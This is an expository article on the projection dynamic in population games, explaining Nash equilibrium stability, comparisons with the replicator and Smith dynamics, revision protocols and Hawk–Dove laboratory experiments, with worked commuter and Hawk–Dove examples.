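# The projection dynamic in population games: how strategy shares move and when Nash equilibria are stable

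## Population games, Nash equilibrium and the meaning of stability

The projection dynamic is a rule from evolutionary game theory, which studies how behaviour in a large population changes over time. It describes how the share of people using each strategy changes as people respond to current payoffs. Operations researchers developed it in the 1990s, largely to model road traffic, and game theorists took it up in 2008. Interest in it centres mostly on Nash equilibria, the situations in which nobody gains by switching strategy. A population may settle into such an equilibrium from any starting point, return to it only after small disturbances, circle it forever, or move away from it.

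### A game among commuters

Sandholm (2015), in *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics*, opens with commuters choosing routes to work. A small version with invented numbers is enough to illustrate the definitions. Commuters in a town can take a highway, a back road or a train. The highway takes 10 + 30x₁ minutes, where x₁ is the share of commuters using it, so the trip lasts 10 minutes when the road is empty and 40 when everybody uses it. The back road always takes 25 minutes and the train always takes 35. A commuter's payoff is the negative of the journey time. Each driver has a negligible effect on the highway's travel time, although the drivers together determine it.

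In a population game, a continuum of agents each choose a strategy, and the payoff to each strategy depends on the shares of the population using each one. Sandholm (2009), in *Population Games and Evolutionary Dynamics*, lists the model's conditions. The agents are many and individually negligible, they interact anonymously (only the distribution of choices matters), they fall into a finite number of roles, and payoffs vary continuously with the distribution. Road traffic, animal conflict and the routing of internet traffic all fit the model.

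The *state* x is the list of strategy shares, non-negative numbers that sum to one. The *payoff vector* F(x) is the list of payoffs to all strategies at that state. If 80% of the commuters drive on the highway and 10% use each alternative, then x = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and F(x) = (−34, −25, −35).

Many population games come from a two-player game. Members of the population meet at random in pairs, and a matrix A records the payoff Aᵢⱼ to someone who plays i against someone who plays j. With n strategies, the expected payoff to strategy i is Fᵢ(x) = Aᵢ₁x₁ + … + Aᵢₙxₙ, or F(x) = Ax for short.

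A state x* is a *Nash equilibrium* if every strategy in use gives the maximum payoff, that is, if x*ᵢ > 0 implies Fᵢ(x*) ≥ Fⱼ(x*) for every strategy j. Unused strategies may have lower payoffs. In the commuting game the only Nash equilibrium is (½, ½, 0), where both roads take 25 minutes and the unused train takes 35. If fewer than half of the commuters used the highway, it would be the fastest option, so everyone else would do better by switching to it. If more than half used it, the drivers on it would do better on the back road.

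The proofs often use an equivalent form of the definition, in which x* is a Nash equilibrium exactly when (y − x*)'F(x*) ≤ 0 for every state y. Here u'v is the sum of the products of matching entries of the lists u and v. The condition means that, with payoffs fixed at their x* values, no other distribution of people over strategies would earn more on average. Operations researchers call a condition of this form a variational inequality.

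### Segments and triangles

With two strategies, the states form a line segment. At one end everyone uses strategy 1, at the other end everyone uses strategy 2, and at the midpoint the population is split evenly.

With three strategies, the possible population states form an equilateral triangle. Each corner is a *pure state*, in which the whole population uses one strategy. Along each edge, nobody uses the strategy of the opposite corner. If the triangle has height one, a strategy's share at any point equals the point's distance from the edge opposite that strategy's corner. The commuting equilibrium (½, ½, 0) is the midpoint of the edge between the highway corner and the back-road corner.

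The *interior* is the set of states where every strategy is in use, and the *boundary* is the set where at least one is unused. The boundary of the segment is its two endpoints, and the boundary of the triangle is its edges and corners. With four strategies, the set of states is a tetrahedron. Games with more strategies follow the same pattern in higher dimensions, which are harder to draw.

With two strategies, the state lies on a segment and can move only left or right, so knowing which strategy is better determines the direction of any sensible adjustment. With three strategies, the state lies in a triangle, and payoffs narrow down the direction without fully determining it. Two reasonable accounts of how people adjust can therefore predict different directions from the same point in the same game.

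### Why equilibrium needs a dynamic

The definition of Nash equilibrium does not explain how a population would reach one. The traditional explanation is that players understand the game completely and correctly foresee what everyone else will do. Sandholm considers this too much to ask in many applications, especially those with many participants. Every population game has at least one Nash equilibrium, but the general proof uses a fixed-point theorem, which shows that an equilibrium exists without showing how to reach it. Sandholm finds simply assuming equilibrium play least convincing in games where no simpler proof of existence is available.

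An *evolutionary dynamic* replaces that assumption with a process in which people reconsider their strategies only occasionally and respond to current conditions without forecasting. It assigns to each population game a differential equation that gives the rate of change of each strategy's share at every state. A *revision protocol* formalizes this behaviour as a rule for how often an individual reconsiders and which strategy the individual switches to.

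In a finite population the state jumps at random, because who reconsiders, and when, is a matter of chance. In a large population, the random path stays close to the solution of the differential equation, with probability near one, over any fixed stretch of time. This result does not extend to an infinite horizon, so convergence of the solution does not guarantee that the behavior of a real population converges. The standard theorem also assumes that the speeds of change vary continuously with the state, which is not true of the projection dynamic at the boundary.

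### The projection dynamic and its usual comparison

*The Projection Dynamic and the Geometry of Population Games* (Lahkar and Sandholm, 2008) defines the projection dynamic as the rule that the state moves in the feasible direction closest to the payoff vector. A feasible direction keeps the shares summing to one and pushes no share below zero. When every strategy is in use, each share changes at a speed equal to its strategy's payoff minus the unweighted average payoff across all strategies.

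The standard comparison is the *replicator dynamic*, which the mathematicians Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced in 1978 as a model of natural selection:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (Fᵢ(x) − F̄(x)), where F̄(x) = x₁F₁(x) + … + xₙFₙ(x).

Here F̄(x) is the average payoff across people, with each strategy weighted by its share. A strategy's percentage growth rate is its payoff minus that average. In the earlier commuting state (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the average journey takes 33.2 minutes, so relative to its size, the back road's share grows at a rate of 8.2 per unit of time, while the highway's shrinks at 0.8 and the train's at 1.8. Multiplying these rates by the shares gives absolute speeds of +0.82, −0.64 and −0.18, which sum to zero, as they must. The plain average of the three journey times is lower, at 31.3 minutes, because it gives the uncrowded back road the same weight as the packed highway.

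The replicator dynamic can also be read as a model of imitation. A person who reconsiders their strategy picks someone at random and, if that person's payoff is higher, copies their strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. Nobody can copy a strategy that nobody uses, so an unused strategy stays unused. For example, if all the commuters spend 40 minutes on the highway while a 25-minute road is empty, they all stay on the highway.

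### Staying close and coming back

A *rest point* is a state that the dynamic leaves unchanged. The stuck highway commuters are at a rest point of the replicator dynamic that is not a Nash equilibrium. Lahkar and Sandholm prove that the rest points of the projection dynamic are exactly the Nash equilibria.

A system can be at rest without being stable, like a marble balanced on top of a ball. Zhang and Nagurney (1995), in *On the Stability of Projected Dynamical Systems*, ask whether a system that starts near an equilibrium will stay near it, and whether it will approach an equilibrium over time. Sandholm (2010), in *Local stability under evolutionary game dynamics*, gives formal definitions for population games that keep these two questions separate.

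A rest point x* is *Lyapunov stable* if for every neighbourhood O of x* there is a neighbourhood O′ of x* such that every solution starting in O′ remains in O. For example, the hanging position of a frictionless pendulum is Lyapunov stable because, after a light tap, the pendulum keeps swinging but stays close to that position.

A rest point is *attracting* if every solution that starts in some neighbourhood of it converges to it. This does not imply Lyapunov stability. For example, if runners on a circular track all run in the same direction and stop at the finish line, they all end up at the line, but a runner who starts one step past it has to go almost all the way round first.

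A rest point with both properties is *asymptotically stable*, like the bottom of a bowl for a marble slowed by friction. The stability is *local* if solutions that start near the point return to it, and *global* if the point is Lyapunov stable and solutions from every state converge to it. A surface with several hollows has a locally stable point at the bottom of each but no globally stable one. Similarly, neither equilibrium in a game with two Nash equilibria can be globally asymptotically stable under the projection dynamic, because every Nash equilibrium is a rest point and a population that starts at one stays there.

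The neighbourhoods of an equilibrium on the boundary contain only states of the game, so they exclude points with negative shares. At (½, ½, 0), the relevant disturbances include a few commuters switching to the train.

Global results require strong conditions on a game's payoffs, and Sandholm observes that a typical game with many strategies meets none of the known ones. Local conditions restrict payoffs only near the equilibrium in question, so they apply far more widely. They also help to choose among equilibria. This was part of Zhang and Nagurney's motive, because the methods of their field could compute several equilibria of one problem without indicating which to expect.

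### Proving stability without solving the equation

Explicit formulas for the solutions of these equations almost never exist, but a *Lyapunov function* can establish stability without them. This is a function L(x) of the state that never increases along solutions. Suppose that L is continuous, zero at x* and positive at every other nearby state. A solution that starts close to x*, where L is small, cannot reach states where L is large, so it stays near x*, and x* is Lyapunov stable. If L also strictly decreases along solutions at every nearby state except x*, solutions that start close enough to x* converge to it, and x* is asymptotically stable. The differential equation gives the rate of change of L directly, so checking whether L decreases does not require solving it.

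The commuters show how short such a proof can be. Close the train, so that only the highway and the back road remain, and let x₂ = 1 − x₁. The payoff difference between the roads is F₁ − F₂ = 25 − (10 + 30x₁) = 30(½ − x₁), and for two strategies the replicator formula reduces to dx₁/dt = x₁x₂(F₁ − F₂). Take L = (x₁ − ½)², the squared distance of the highway share from its equilibrium value. Its rate of change is

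dL/dt = 2(x₁ − ½) · x₁x₂ · 30(½ − x₁) = −60 x₁x₂ (x₁ − ½)².

This is negative whenever both roads are in use and the split is uneven. The even split is therefore locally asymptotically stable and attracts every interior state. The only exceptions are the two endpoints, where x₁x₂ is zero and the shares do not change, so the even split is not globally stable under the replicator dynamic.

Squared distance is also the natural first function to try when proving stability under the projection dynamic. Nagurney and Zhang (1997), in *Projected Dynamical Systems in the Formulation, Stability Analysis, and Computation*, used it for a broad class of games that includes models of road congestion, and Lahkar and Sandholm later gave a shorter proof.

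Distance is not always the right quantity to track. A *strict equilibrium* is a pure state at which the strategy in use earns a strictly higher payoff than every other. Suppose the town widens the highway, so the trip takes 10 + 12x₁ minutes. With everyone on it, the drive takes 22 minutes, less than either alternative, so this state is a strict equilibrium. Sandholm (2012), in *Local Stability of Strict Equilibria under Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, uses the function L(x) = (eₖ − x)'F(eₖ), where eₖ is the equilibrium state. For the widened highway, L is 3x₂ + 13x₃, which weights the share of people using each alternative by the minutes a person would lose by choosing it while everyone else took the highway. Sandholm proves that L falls near the equilibrium whenever the correlation between the strategies' growth rates and their payoffs stays above some fixed positive number.

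Under that condition the best strategy can lose users for a while. Suppose that, of every thousand commuters, four leave the train and one leaves the highway, and all five switch to the back road. The highway has lost users, yet L has fallen, since 3 × 5 − 13 × 4 = −37. Once the train is empty, L can keep falling only if people return to the highway.

### Who found the rule

The mathematics behind the projection dynamic predates its use in game theory. In 1973 C. Henry proved that solutions exist for a general class of differential equations that includes it. *Projected Dynamical Systems and Evolutionary Variational Inequalities via Hilbert Spaces with Applications* (Cojocaru, Daniele and Nagurney, 2005) traces the same idea through Bernard Cornet's work and a 1984 book by Jean-Pierre Aubin and Arrigo Cellina. In economics, Daniel Friedman proposed a "linear dynamic" in 1991 that matches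 the projection dynamic when every strategy is in use, but keeps unused strategies at zero however high their payoffs.

In 1993, Paul Dupuis and Anna Nagurney introduced projected dynamical systems, the form of the projected equation that operations researchers use. They showed that the rest points of these systems solve the matching variational inequality, and applied the systems to oligopoly, trade between regions and traffic. Papers on these systems usually let F stand for costs, so their equation has a minus sign that the game theorists' version lacks. Zhang and Nagurney's 1995 paper began the study of their stability. It gives two examples in which adding constraints, with the forces unchanged, makes an unstable point stable or a stable point unstable.

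They then turned to drivers in *On the local and global stability of a travel route choice adjustment* (Zhang and Nagurney, 1996) and wrote a book, *Projected dynamical systems and variational inequalities with applications* (Nagurney and Zhang, 1996). Their 1997 article fixes the number of travellers, so the set of possible route choices is exactly the state space of a population game. This may be why Lahkar and Sandholm credit that article with introducing the dynamic. In 2008, Lahkar and Sandholm gave the game-theoretic account, including a revision protocol that generates the dynamic from individual choices.

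Writers sometimes mistakenly attribute the rule to Ding Zhang alone, usually citing the 1996 article on route choice. Zhang and Nagurney wrote that article together, as they did the book and the papers of 1995 and 1997. The article's abstract credits the underlying route-choice model to Dupuis and Nagurney.

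## How mass flows between strategies: a Hawk–Dove population

While every strategy is in use, the projection dynamic reduces to one line of arithmetic:

dxᵢ/dt = Fᵢ(x) − (1/n)(F₁(x) + … + Fₙ(x)).

The subtracted term is the unweighted average of the strategies' payoffs. A strategy with a payoff one unit above that average gains share at speed one, whether half of the population uses it or a thousandth. The same formula holds at the boundary of the state space as long as every unused strategy has a payoff at least equal to the unweighted average. The next section gives the rule for the other cases.

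### Solving Hawk–Dove

John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the Hawk–Dove game in 1973 to study fights between animals. Two animals meet over a resource worth 2. Two Doves share it and get 1 each. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets 2 and the Dove gets 0. Two Hawks fight, and their injuries leave each with −1 on average. If pairs meet at random, the payoffs are F_H = 2x_D − x_H for Hawks and F_D = x_D for Doves. Lahkar and Sandholm use this version as an illustration.

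The Hawks' advantage is F_H − F_D = x_D − x_H = 1 − 2x_H. It is positive while Hawks are a minority and negative once they are a majority, so the only Nash equilibrium is an even split. With two strategies the plain average lies halfway between the two payoffs, and each share therefore moves at half the payoff gap:

dx_H/dt = (1 − 2x_H)/2 = ½ − x_H.

The speed equals the distance still to go, which makes this one of the rare cases with an explicit solution:

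x_H(t) = ½ + (x_H(0) − ½)e^(−t).

A population that starts with no Hawks has a Hawk share of about 0.32 at t = 1, 0.43 at t = 2 and 0.48 at t = 3. One that starts with only Hawks has shares of about 0.68, 0.57 and 0.52 at the same times. Every solution keeps getting closer to the even split without overshooting it, so the equilibrium is globally asymptotically stable.

Little of this depends on the particular numbers. In any two-strategy game, the share of strategy 1 changes at rate ½(F₁ − F₂). Suppose strategy 1 has a higher payoff than strategy 2 whenever its share is below some level x*, and a lower payoff whenever its share is above x*. Then the population moves towards x* from both sides, including from the endpoints, so x* is globally asymptotically stable.

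The replicator dynamic moves the Hawk share in the same direction, but at a rate of x_H(1 − x_H)(1 − 2x_H). With no Hawks, this rate is zero and the population stays entirely Dove. With a few Hawks, the share grows slowly at first. It takes about 5.0 time units to reach 0.32 from one Hawk in a hundred, 7.4 from one in a thousand, and 14.3 from one in a million. The projection dynamic takes about one unit from any of these starts. Because the length of a time unit is a convention in both models, the useful comparison is how much the time taken depends on the starting share.

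The replicator dynamic is more sensible when strategies are inherited, because a population without Hawks cannot breed one. The projection dynamic better suits people who know that an aggressive option exists, since they can try it without having seen anyone else do so.

### Three ways to move the same people

Subtracting an average is the same as averaging the differences:

Fᵢ − (1/n)(F₁ + … + Fₙ) = (1/n)[(Fᵢ − F₁) + … + (Fᵢ − Fₙ)].

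Each term on the right is a flow between two strategies. For every pair, people move from the worse strategy to the better one at a speed equal to the payoff difference divided by n, so the two strategies' shares affect the speed only through the payoffs. *The Projection Dynamic and the Replicator Dynamic* (Sandholm, Dokumacı and Lahkar, 2008) derives the interior rule in this way.

The replicator dynamic also breaks down into pairwise flows, but the flow from j to i is xᵢxⱼ(Fᵢ − Fⱼ), so both shares matter. The Smith dynamic, which M. J. Smith proposed in 1984 for drivers changing routes, lies between the projection and replicator dynamics. People leave a strategy for each better one at a rate equal to the payoff difference, so the flow from j to a better strategy i is xⱼ(Fᵢ − Fⱼ), and only j's share matters.

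A state with shares (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and payoffs (4, 2, 0) separates the three rules.

| | Projection | Replicator | Smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow from 2 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Flow from 3 to 1 | 1.33 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Flow from 3 to 2 | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Net growth of strategy 1 | +2 | +0.70 | +1.40 |
| Net growth of strategy 2 | 0 | −0.18 | −0.20 |
| Net growth of strategy 3 | −2 | −0.52 | −1.20 |

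Strategy 2's payoff of 2 equals the unweighted average of the strategies' payoffs. Under the projection dynamic, it gains 0.67 from strategy 3 and loses 0.67 to strategy 1, so its share does not change. Under the replicator dynamic, its share shrinks because the share-weighted average payoff is 2.6.

Strategy 3 is disappearing faster. It holds a fifth of the population and loses share at speed 2, so at constant payoffs its share would reach zero after a tenth of a time unit. Under the replicator dynamic, its losses would shrink along with its share, which would never reach zero.

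For any two strategies in use, the difference xᵢ − xⱼ changes at rate Fᵢ − Fⱼ under the projection dynamic, because the average cancels. Under the replicator dynamic, Fᵢ − Fⱼ is instead the percentage growth rate of the ratio xᵢ/xⱼ. In the table, the lead of strategy 1 over strategy 2 grows at 2 − 0 = 2 under the projection dynamic. Under the Smith dynamic it grows at 1.6, a rate that also depends on the shares.

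Sandholm and colleagues attribute this similarity to a property they call inflow–outflow symmetry. In most models, a strategy's own share affects how many people leave it but not how many join it. Under imitation, both flows are proportional to the share, while under the projection dynamic, neither depends on it. Lahkar and Sandholm had expected the projection dynamic to behave most like the Smith dynamic and others in which people assess payoffs directly, and were surprised that it most resembled a model of imitation.

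### Revision driven by insecurity

A revision protocol gives, for each pair of strategies i and j, the rate at which a person using i switches to j. The flow from i to j is this rate multiplied by xᵢ, the share of people using i. In the projection dynamic this flow does not depend on xᵢ, so the individual rate must contain 1/xᵢ to cancel it. People therefore abandon a strategy faster when fewer others use it. Lahkar and Sandholm call this "revision driven by insecurity".

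Three existing imitation protocols lead to the replicator dynamic. In each, the switching rate contains xⱼ, the chance of picking a user of strategy j to copy. Sandholm and colleagues show that replacing xⱼ with 1/(nxᵢ) in any of the three gives the interior projection dynamic.

| What the person responds to | Imitation: rate from i to j | Insecurity: rate from i to j |
|---|---|---|
| Both payoffs | xⱼ[Fⱼ − Fᵢ]₊ | [Fⱼ − Fᵢ]₊ / (nxᵢ) |
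| Dissatisfaction with the current payoff | xⱼ(K − Fᵢ) | (K − Fᵢ) / (nxᵢ) |
| Success of the alternative | xⱼ(Fⱼ + K) | (Fⱼ + K) / (nxᵢ) |

The plus sign after a bracket means that a negative value counts as zero, and K is a constant large enough to keep the rates positive. In the top row, the insecure person considers switching at a rate inversely proportional to their strategy's popularity, picks an alternative at random from the list of strategies, and adopts it with a probability proportional to the payoff gain.

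The other two rows involve much more switching for the same net flow. With dissatisfaction and K = 5 in the three-strategy example, people move from strategy 3 to strategy 1 at rate 5/3. They also move from 1 to 3 at rate 1/3, because even users of the best strategy are a little dissatisfied. K cancels when we subtract the two rates, so the net flow is 4/3, as in the earlier table.

These protocols work only while every strategy is in use, because they divide by every strategy's share. Lahkar and Sandholm's protocol also works on the boundary, where some strategies are unused. Agents compare their payoff with the unweighted average. Those below the average leave their strategy at a rate equal to their shortfall divided by the strategy's share, and they choose among the above-average strategies in proportion to how far each one's payoff exceeds the average.

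In the example, strategy 3's payoff is 2 below the unweighted average, so its users leave at rate 2/0.2 = 10, all of them for strategy 1. Users of strategy 2 do not switch. The matching imitation protocol instead compares payoffs with the population's average payoff of 2.6. Users of strategy 2 then leave at rate 0.6 and users of strategy 3 at rate 2.6, which gives the same losses as the replicator dynamic, 0.18 and 0.52.

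So the same net growth of (2, 0, −2) can come from people passing through strategy 2 or skipping it, and we could not tell which from data on shares alone.

### How fast can a person change their mind?

The factor 1/xᵢ is also the weak point, because it makes the switching rate grow without bound as a strategy's share approaches zero. In the example, a user of strategy 3 switches at rate 10 when the strategy's share is 0.2, at rate 100 when it is 0.02, and at rate 1,000 when it is 0.002.

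Sandholm gives each person a random alarm clock that rings at an average rate R, and people can switch strategies only when their clocks ring. R must be at least as large as a person's total switching rate at every state, but no finite R is large enough here, because that rate grows without bound as a strategy's share approaches zero. With N people, the smallest positive share is 1/N, so the switching rate has a maximum, but that maximum grows in proportion to N. The standard theorem for approximating individual switching with the differential equation keeps R fixed as N grows, so its assumptions do not hold here.

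Lahkar and Sandholm respond in a footnote by describing a sampling process. Suppose that at every moment each person draws members of the population at random until they find someone who uses their own strategy, then considers switching at a rate proportional to the number of draws. The expected number of draws is 1/xᵢ, where xᵢ is the strategy's share of the population, so it is 5 for a share of 0.2 and 500 for a share of 0.002.

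The story explains why the rate should be 1/xᵢ and not some other decreasing function. But it sets no upper bound on the rate, because it doesn't limit how many people someone can sample in an instant. It also fits badly with the assumption that people reconsider only occasionally.

Another difficulty is that Lahkar and Sandholm's protocol requires people to know an average payoff, which Sandholm suggests may be too much to expect in typical applications. The pairwise protocol in the top row of the table requires only two payoffs and some sense of how popular one's own strategy is, but it does not work at the boundary. In 2015, Sandholm called the projection dynamic "mathematically appealing" but said that its jumps at the boundary raise doubts about applying it.

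### Listing Dove twice

In the pairwise protocol an insecure person chooses from a list of strategies, so the result should depend on which strategies are listed. Suppose the modeller enters Dove twice, as "yield" and "give way", with identical payoffs. The conflict is unchanged, but the unweighted average payoff becomes (F_H + 2F_D)/3, and the rate at which the Hawk share changes rises from 1/2 to 2/3 of the payoff gap. A population that starts without Hawks then reaches a Hawk share of 0.37 at t = 1, instead of 0.32. If Hawk is listed a times and Dove b times, the rate is ab/(a + b) times the gap.

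Under the replicator dynamic, the Hawk share changes at rate x_H(1 − x_H)(F_H − F_D) whether Dove is listed once or twice, because imitators meet Doves in proportion to their total share. Under the Smith dynamic, a second Dove label has no effect while Hawks are gaining, but it doubles the rate at which Hawks leave once Dove is the better strategy, because they then have two better options.

In Hawk–Dove, listing a strategy twice changes only the speed of movement, and the even split remains globally stable. With three strategies, a duplicate can also change the direction. At the earlier payoffs (4, 2, 0), for example, strategy 2's share stays constant. Listing strategy 3 twice lowers the plain average payoff to 1.5, so strategy 2 grows at 0.5. Listing strategy 1 twice raises the average to 2.5, so strategy 2 shrinks at 0.5.

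Stability can depend on how the strategies are listed. In one version of Rock–Paper–Scissors, ties pay nothing. When Paper meets Rock, Paper gains 4 and Rock loses 1. When Scissors meets Paper, Scissors gains 1 and Paper loses 2. When Rock meets Scissors, Rock gains 1 and Scissors loses 2. The equilibrium has 20% Rock, 40% Paper and 40% Scissors. Under the projection dynamic, small deviations from it spiral inwards and shrink as e^(−t/6). If Scissors is listed under two labels, both in use, small deviations in the total shares of the three strategies instead spiral outwards and grow as e^(t/8).

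I don't think this is fatal in every application. Routes through a road network are at least physical, so a modeller can count them. But the modeller still has to decide whether two routes that differ by one side street are one strategy or two, and under the projection dynamic that decision can affect whether an equilibrium is stable.

### Hawks and Doves in the laboratory

Early experiments on Hawk–Dove populations had people choose simultaneously in repeated rounds, with mixed results. *Separating the Hawks from the Doves* (Oprea, Henwood and Friedman, 2011) describes one study with up to 70 rounds that found no convergence in a single population. Their own experiment let people switch strategies at any moment.

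The experiment had eight sessions at the University of California, Santa Cruz, seven with 12 students and one with 10. Each session had 20 two-minute periods. The computer assigned each student a random starting strategy, labelled neutrally as A or B. Students could switch as often as they liked while the screen showed their current payoff and their opponents' average behaviour. A Hawk earned 0 against a Hawk and 15 against a Dove, while a Dove earned 3 against a Hawk and 9 against a Dove. The Hawks' payoff advantage is 6 − 9x_H, where x_H is the share of Hawks, so the equilibrium has two-thirds Hawks.

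In half of the periods, everyone played against everyone else in the session. The average Hawk share started near one half, as the random assignment implies, reached 0.67 within a few seconds and stayed close to that level. Each student earns 5 in the equilibrium but would earn 9 if everyone played Dove.

This is good evidence that the mixed equilibrium attracts a real population, but it does not favour the projection dynamic over other dynamics. Any rule that moves people towards the better strategy predicts the same convergence from a mixed start. Their predictions differ when the population starts with no Hawks, which the random assignment made very unlikely.

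Only about 60% of the students were using the better strategy at any given time, and this share showed no trend, probably because the two payoffs were almost equal after the first few seconds. Most students also seem to have specialised in one strategy rather than mixing. A proper test of insecurity would compare how often people abandon rare and common strategies when the payoffs of both fall short by the same amount. Average Hawk shares do not show this.

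In the other half of the periods, the experimenters split the session into two groups, and each student played only against the other group. The students did not know which arrangement they were in. Under the projection dynamic with these payoffs, each group's Hawk share changes at a rate of 3 minus 4.5 times the other group's Hawk share. The difference between the two shares grows as e^(4.5t), so the mixed equilibrium is unstable. One group should end up all Hawk and the other all Dove. The replicator dynamic predicts the same separation.

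The groups moved apart, but not completely. By the end of a period, their Hawk shares differed by about 60 percentage points, compared with 23 in the single population, where chance alone produces some difference.

Both dynamics also predict that the group that starts with more Hawks will become the Hawk group. The data support this only in part. Starting shares mattered when one group started above two-thirds Hawks and the other below. When both started on the same side of two-thirds, Oprea and colleagues detected no effect, and the group that had been more hawkish in the previous period usually was again. Neither dynamic can account for this influence of the previous period, because both are differential equations in the current shares.

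In a later Düsseldorf experiment with the same payoffs, reported in *Equilibrium Selection with Coupled Populations in Hawk-Dove Games*, Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2016) mixed the two arrangements by giving encounters with the other group a weight κ and encounters within one's own group a weight 1 − κ. They analysed the replicator dynamic, but the projection dynamic is easier to solve here. Under the projection dynamic, the difference between the groups' Hawk shares is proportional to e^(4.5(2κ − 1)t) while both groups use both strategies. It shrinks if κ is below one half and grows if κ is above it, the same threshold they derive for the replicator dynamic.

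The 144 participants, 24 to a session, played for 210 seconds at each of six values of κ. For κ up to 0.4, the two groups' Hawk shares stayed within 0.13 of each other over the last minute. At κ = 1 they differed by 0.93 on average. Just past the threshold, at κ = 0.6, theory predicts a difference of 0.83, with one group all Hawk and the other one-sixth Hawk. The observed difference averaged only 0.29 and varied a great deal between sessions.

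The Düsseldorf participants also played Hawk too rarely, averaging about 58% where the theory predicts 67%. Benndorf and Martínez-Martínez (2017) attribute this shortfall, and the weak separation at κ = 0.6, to noise. If people usually but not always choose the better strategy, their mistakes pull the Hawk share towards one half. The projection dynamic cannot reproduce the shortfall, because its rest points are exactly the Nash equilibria. The Santa Cruz students came much closer to two-thirds with identical payoffs, so the size of the bias must depend on other features of the design or on the participants.

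Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2021) extended the experiment to 48 variants of two-strategy games. Their results again largely confirmed the theory, with some systematic deviations.

Whether two groups separate into Hawks and Doves depends on how people revise their strategies. Arigapudi and Heller (2025), in *Stable mixing in Hawk–Dove Games under best experienced payoff dynamics*, consider people who occasionally try each strategy a few times and adopt the one that gave the highest payoff. Two such groups often settle at a stable mixture of Hawks and Doves, whereas in the same setting the projection and replicator dynamics move one group toward Hawk and the other toward Dove.

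## What happens when a strategy runs out: the rule at edges and pure states

The interior formula sets a strategy's speed without regard to how much share the strategy has left. In the earlier three-strategy example, with payoffs held at (4, 2, 0), strategy 3 runs out when the state reaches (0.7, 0.3, 0). The formula still gives strategy 3 a speed of −2, which would take its share below zero.

The projection dynamic then switches to the possible motion closest to the payoff vector, which is (1, −1, 0). Strategy 1 keeps growing, at half its former speed. Strategy 2's share had been constant but now falls at speed 1, because nobody is left on strategy 3 to replace the people who leave strategy 2 for strategy 1.

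### The closest feasible direction

The feasible directions at a state x are the lists of speeds z = (z₁, …, zₙ) that sum to zero and give no unused strategy a negative speed. They form the *tangent cone* at x, which is a cone because multiplying a feasible direction by any positive number gives another feasible direction. In the triangle of a three-strategy game, every direction is feasible from an interior state, half are feasible from a point on an edge, and those within a 60-degree wedge are feasible from a corner.

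The *closest-point projection* is the feasible direction z with the smallest squared distance (z₁ − F₁)² + … + (zₙ − Fₙ)² from the payoff vector. A short argument reduces this minimisation to averaging.

Suppose z is the closest feasible direction, and compare two strategies that are both free to speed up or slow down a little. The gaps Fᵢ − zᵢ must be the same for both. If they differed, shifting some speed from the strategy with the smaller gap to the one with the larger gap would bring z closer to the payoffs. Call the common gap μ, so that every free strategy moves at speed Fᵢ − μ. An unused strategy held at speed zero must have a payoff of at most μ, since otherwise a little positive speed would bring z closer. The speeds sum to zero, so μ is the plain average payoff of the free strategies. Lahkar and Sandholm derive the same conditions with Lagrange multipliers and prove that the following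 procedure finds μ:

1. Average the payoffs of the strategies in use.
2. Go through the unused strategies from the best paid down. Add each one to the average as long as its payoff beats the average so far.
3. Stop at the first that fails. That strategy and all those below it stay at zero, and every strategy in the average moves at its payoff minus the final average.

Four small cases show the procedure at work.

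| State | Payoffs | Average of used strategies | Final average | Speeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (4, 1, 3) | 5/2 | 8/3 | (4/3, −5/3, 1/3) |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (4, 1, 2) | 5/2 | 5/2 | (3/2, −3/2, 0) |
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 2, 5) | 1 | 3 | (−2, 0, 2) |
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 4, 5) | 1 | 10/3 | (−7/3, 2/3, 5/3) |

On the edge where only strategies 1 and 2 are in use, their payoffs are 4 and 1, which average 2.5. If strategy 3 has a payoff of 3, it is included in the average and its share starts to grow. If its payoff is 2, its share stays at zero, even though its payoff is twice that of strategy 2. In terms of pairwise flows, strategy 3 would gain 1/3 from strategy 2 and lose 2/3 to strategy 1, so it could never build up a share.

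When the whole population uses strategy 1, the average payoff of the used strategies is just strategy 1's payoff. With payoffs (1, 2, 5), strategy 3 joins first and raises the average from 1 to 3. Strategy 2's payoff is higher than strategy 1's but lower than the new average, so its share stays at zero. The order matters because if strategy 2 had joined before strategy 3, the final average would have been 8/3 and strategy 2's speed −2/3, which is impossible because an unused strategy's share cannot fall. With payoffs (1, 4, 5), strategy 2's payoff is above the raised average, so both unused strategies grow.

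By the same arithmetic, the commuters who were stuck under the replicator dynamic start to switch under the projection dynamic. All of them spend 40 minutes on the highway while a 25-minute back road and a 35-minute train run empty. Including the back road raises the average payoff from −40 to −32.5. The train's payoff of −35 is below that average, so nobody takes the train, although it would save each driver five minutes. The highway loses share at speed 7.5, and the back road gains share at the same speed.

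Under the projection dynamic, a pure state is at rest exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium. If no unused strategy has a higher payoff than the one in use, the average includes only the strategy in use, so its share doesn't change. If some unused strategy has a higher payoff, the average includes the best such strategy and rises above the payoff of the strategy in use, which then loses share. Under the replicator dynamic, by contrast, every pure state is at rest.

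### Why every rest point is a Nash equilibrium

The same equivalence holds at every state. The proof also uses the *normal cone* at x, which is the set of all vectors v with z'v ≤ 0 for every feasible direction z. These vectors make a right or obtuse angle with every direction in which the state can move.

The payoff vector F(x) lies in the normal cone at x exactly when x is a Nash equilibrium. By the equivalent definition given earlier, x is a Nash equilibrium if (y − x)'F(x) ≤ 0 for every state y. Every feasible direction from x is a positive multiple of y − x for some state y, so this condition is the same as z'F(x) ≤ 0 for every feasible direction z, which is what it means for F(x) to lie in the normal cone.

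At (0.5, 0.5, 0), for example, the normal cone consists of the payoff vectors with F₁ = F₂ ≥ F₃. At the pure state (1, 0, 0), it consists of those with F₁ ≥ F₂ and F₁ ≥ F₃. At an interior state, it contains only vectors whose entries are all equal.

The French mathematician Jean-Jacques Moreau supplied the remaining step. His decomposition theorem splits any vector v, in exactly one way, into a part t in the tangent cone and a part r in the normal cone that are at right angles to each other, so that t'r = 0. The part t is also the feasible direction closest to v. For the payoffs (4, 1, 2) on the edge, the split is

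(4, 1, 2) = (3/2, −3/2, 0) + (5/2, 5/2, 2).

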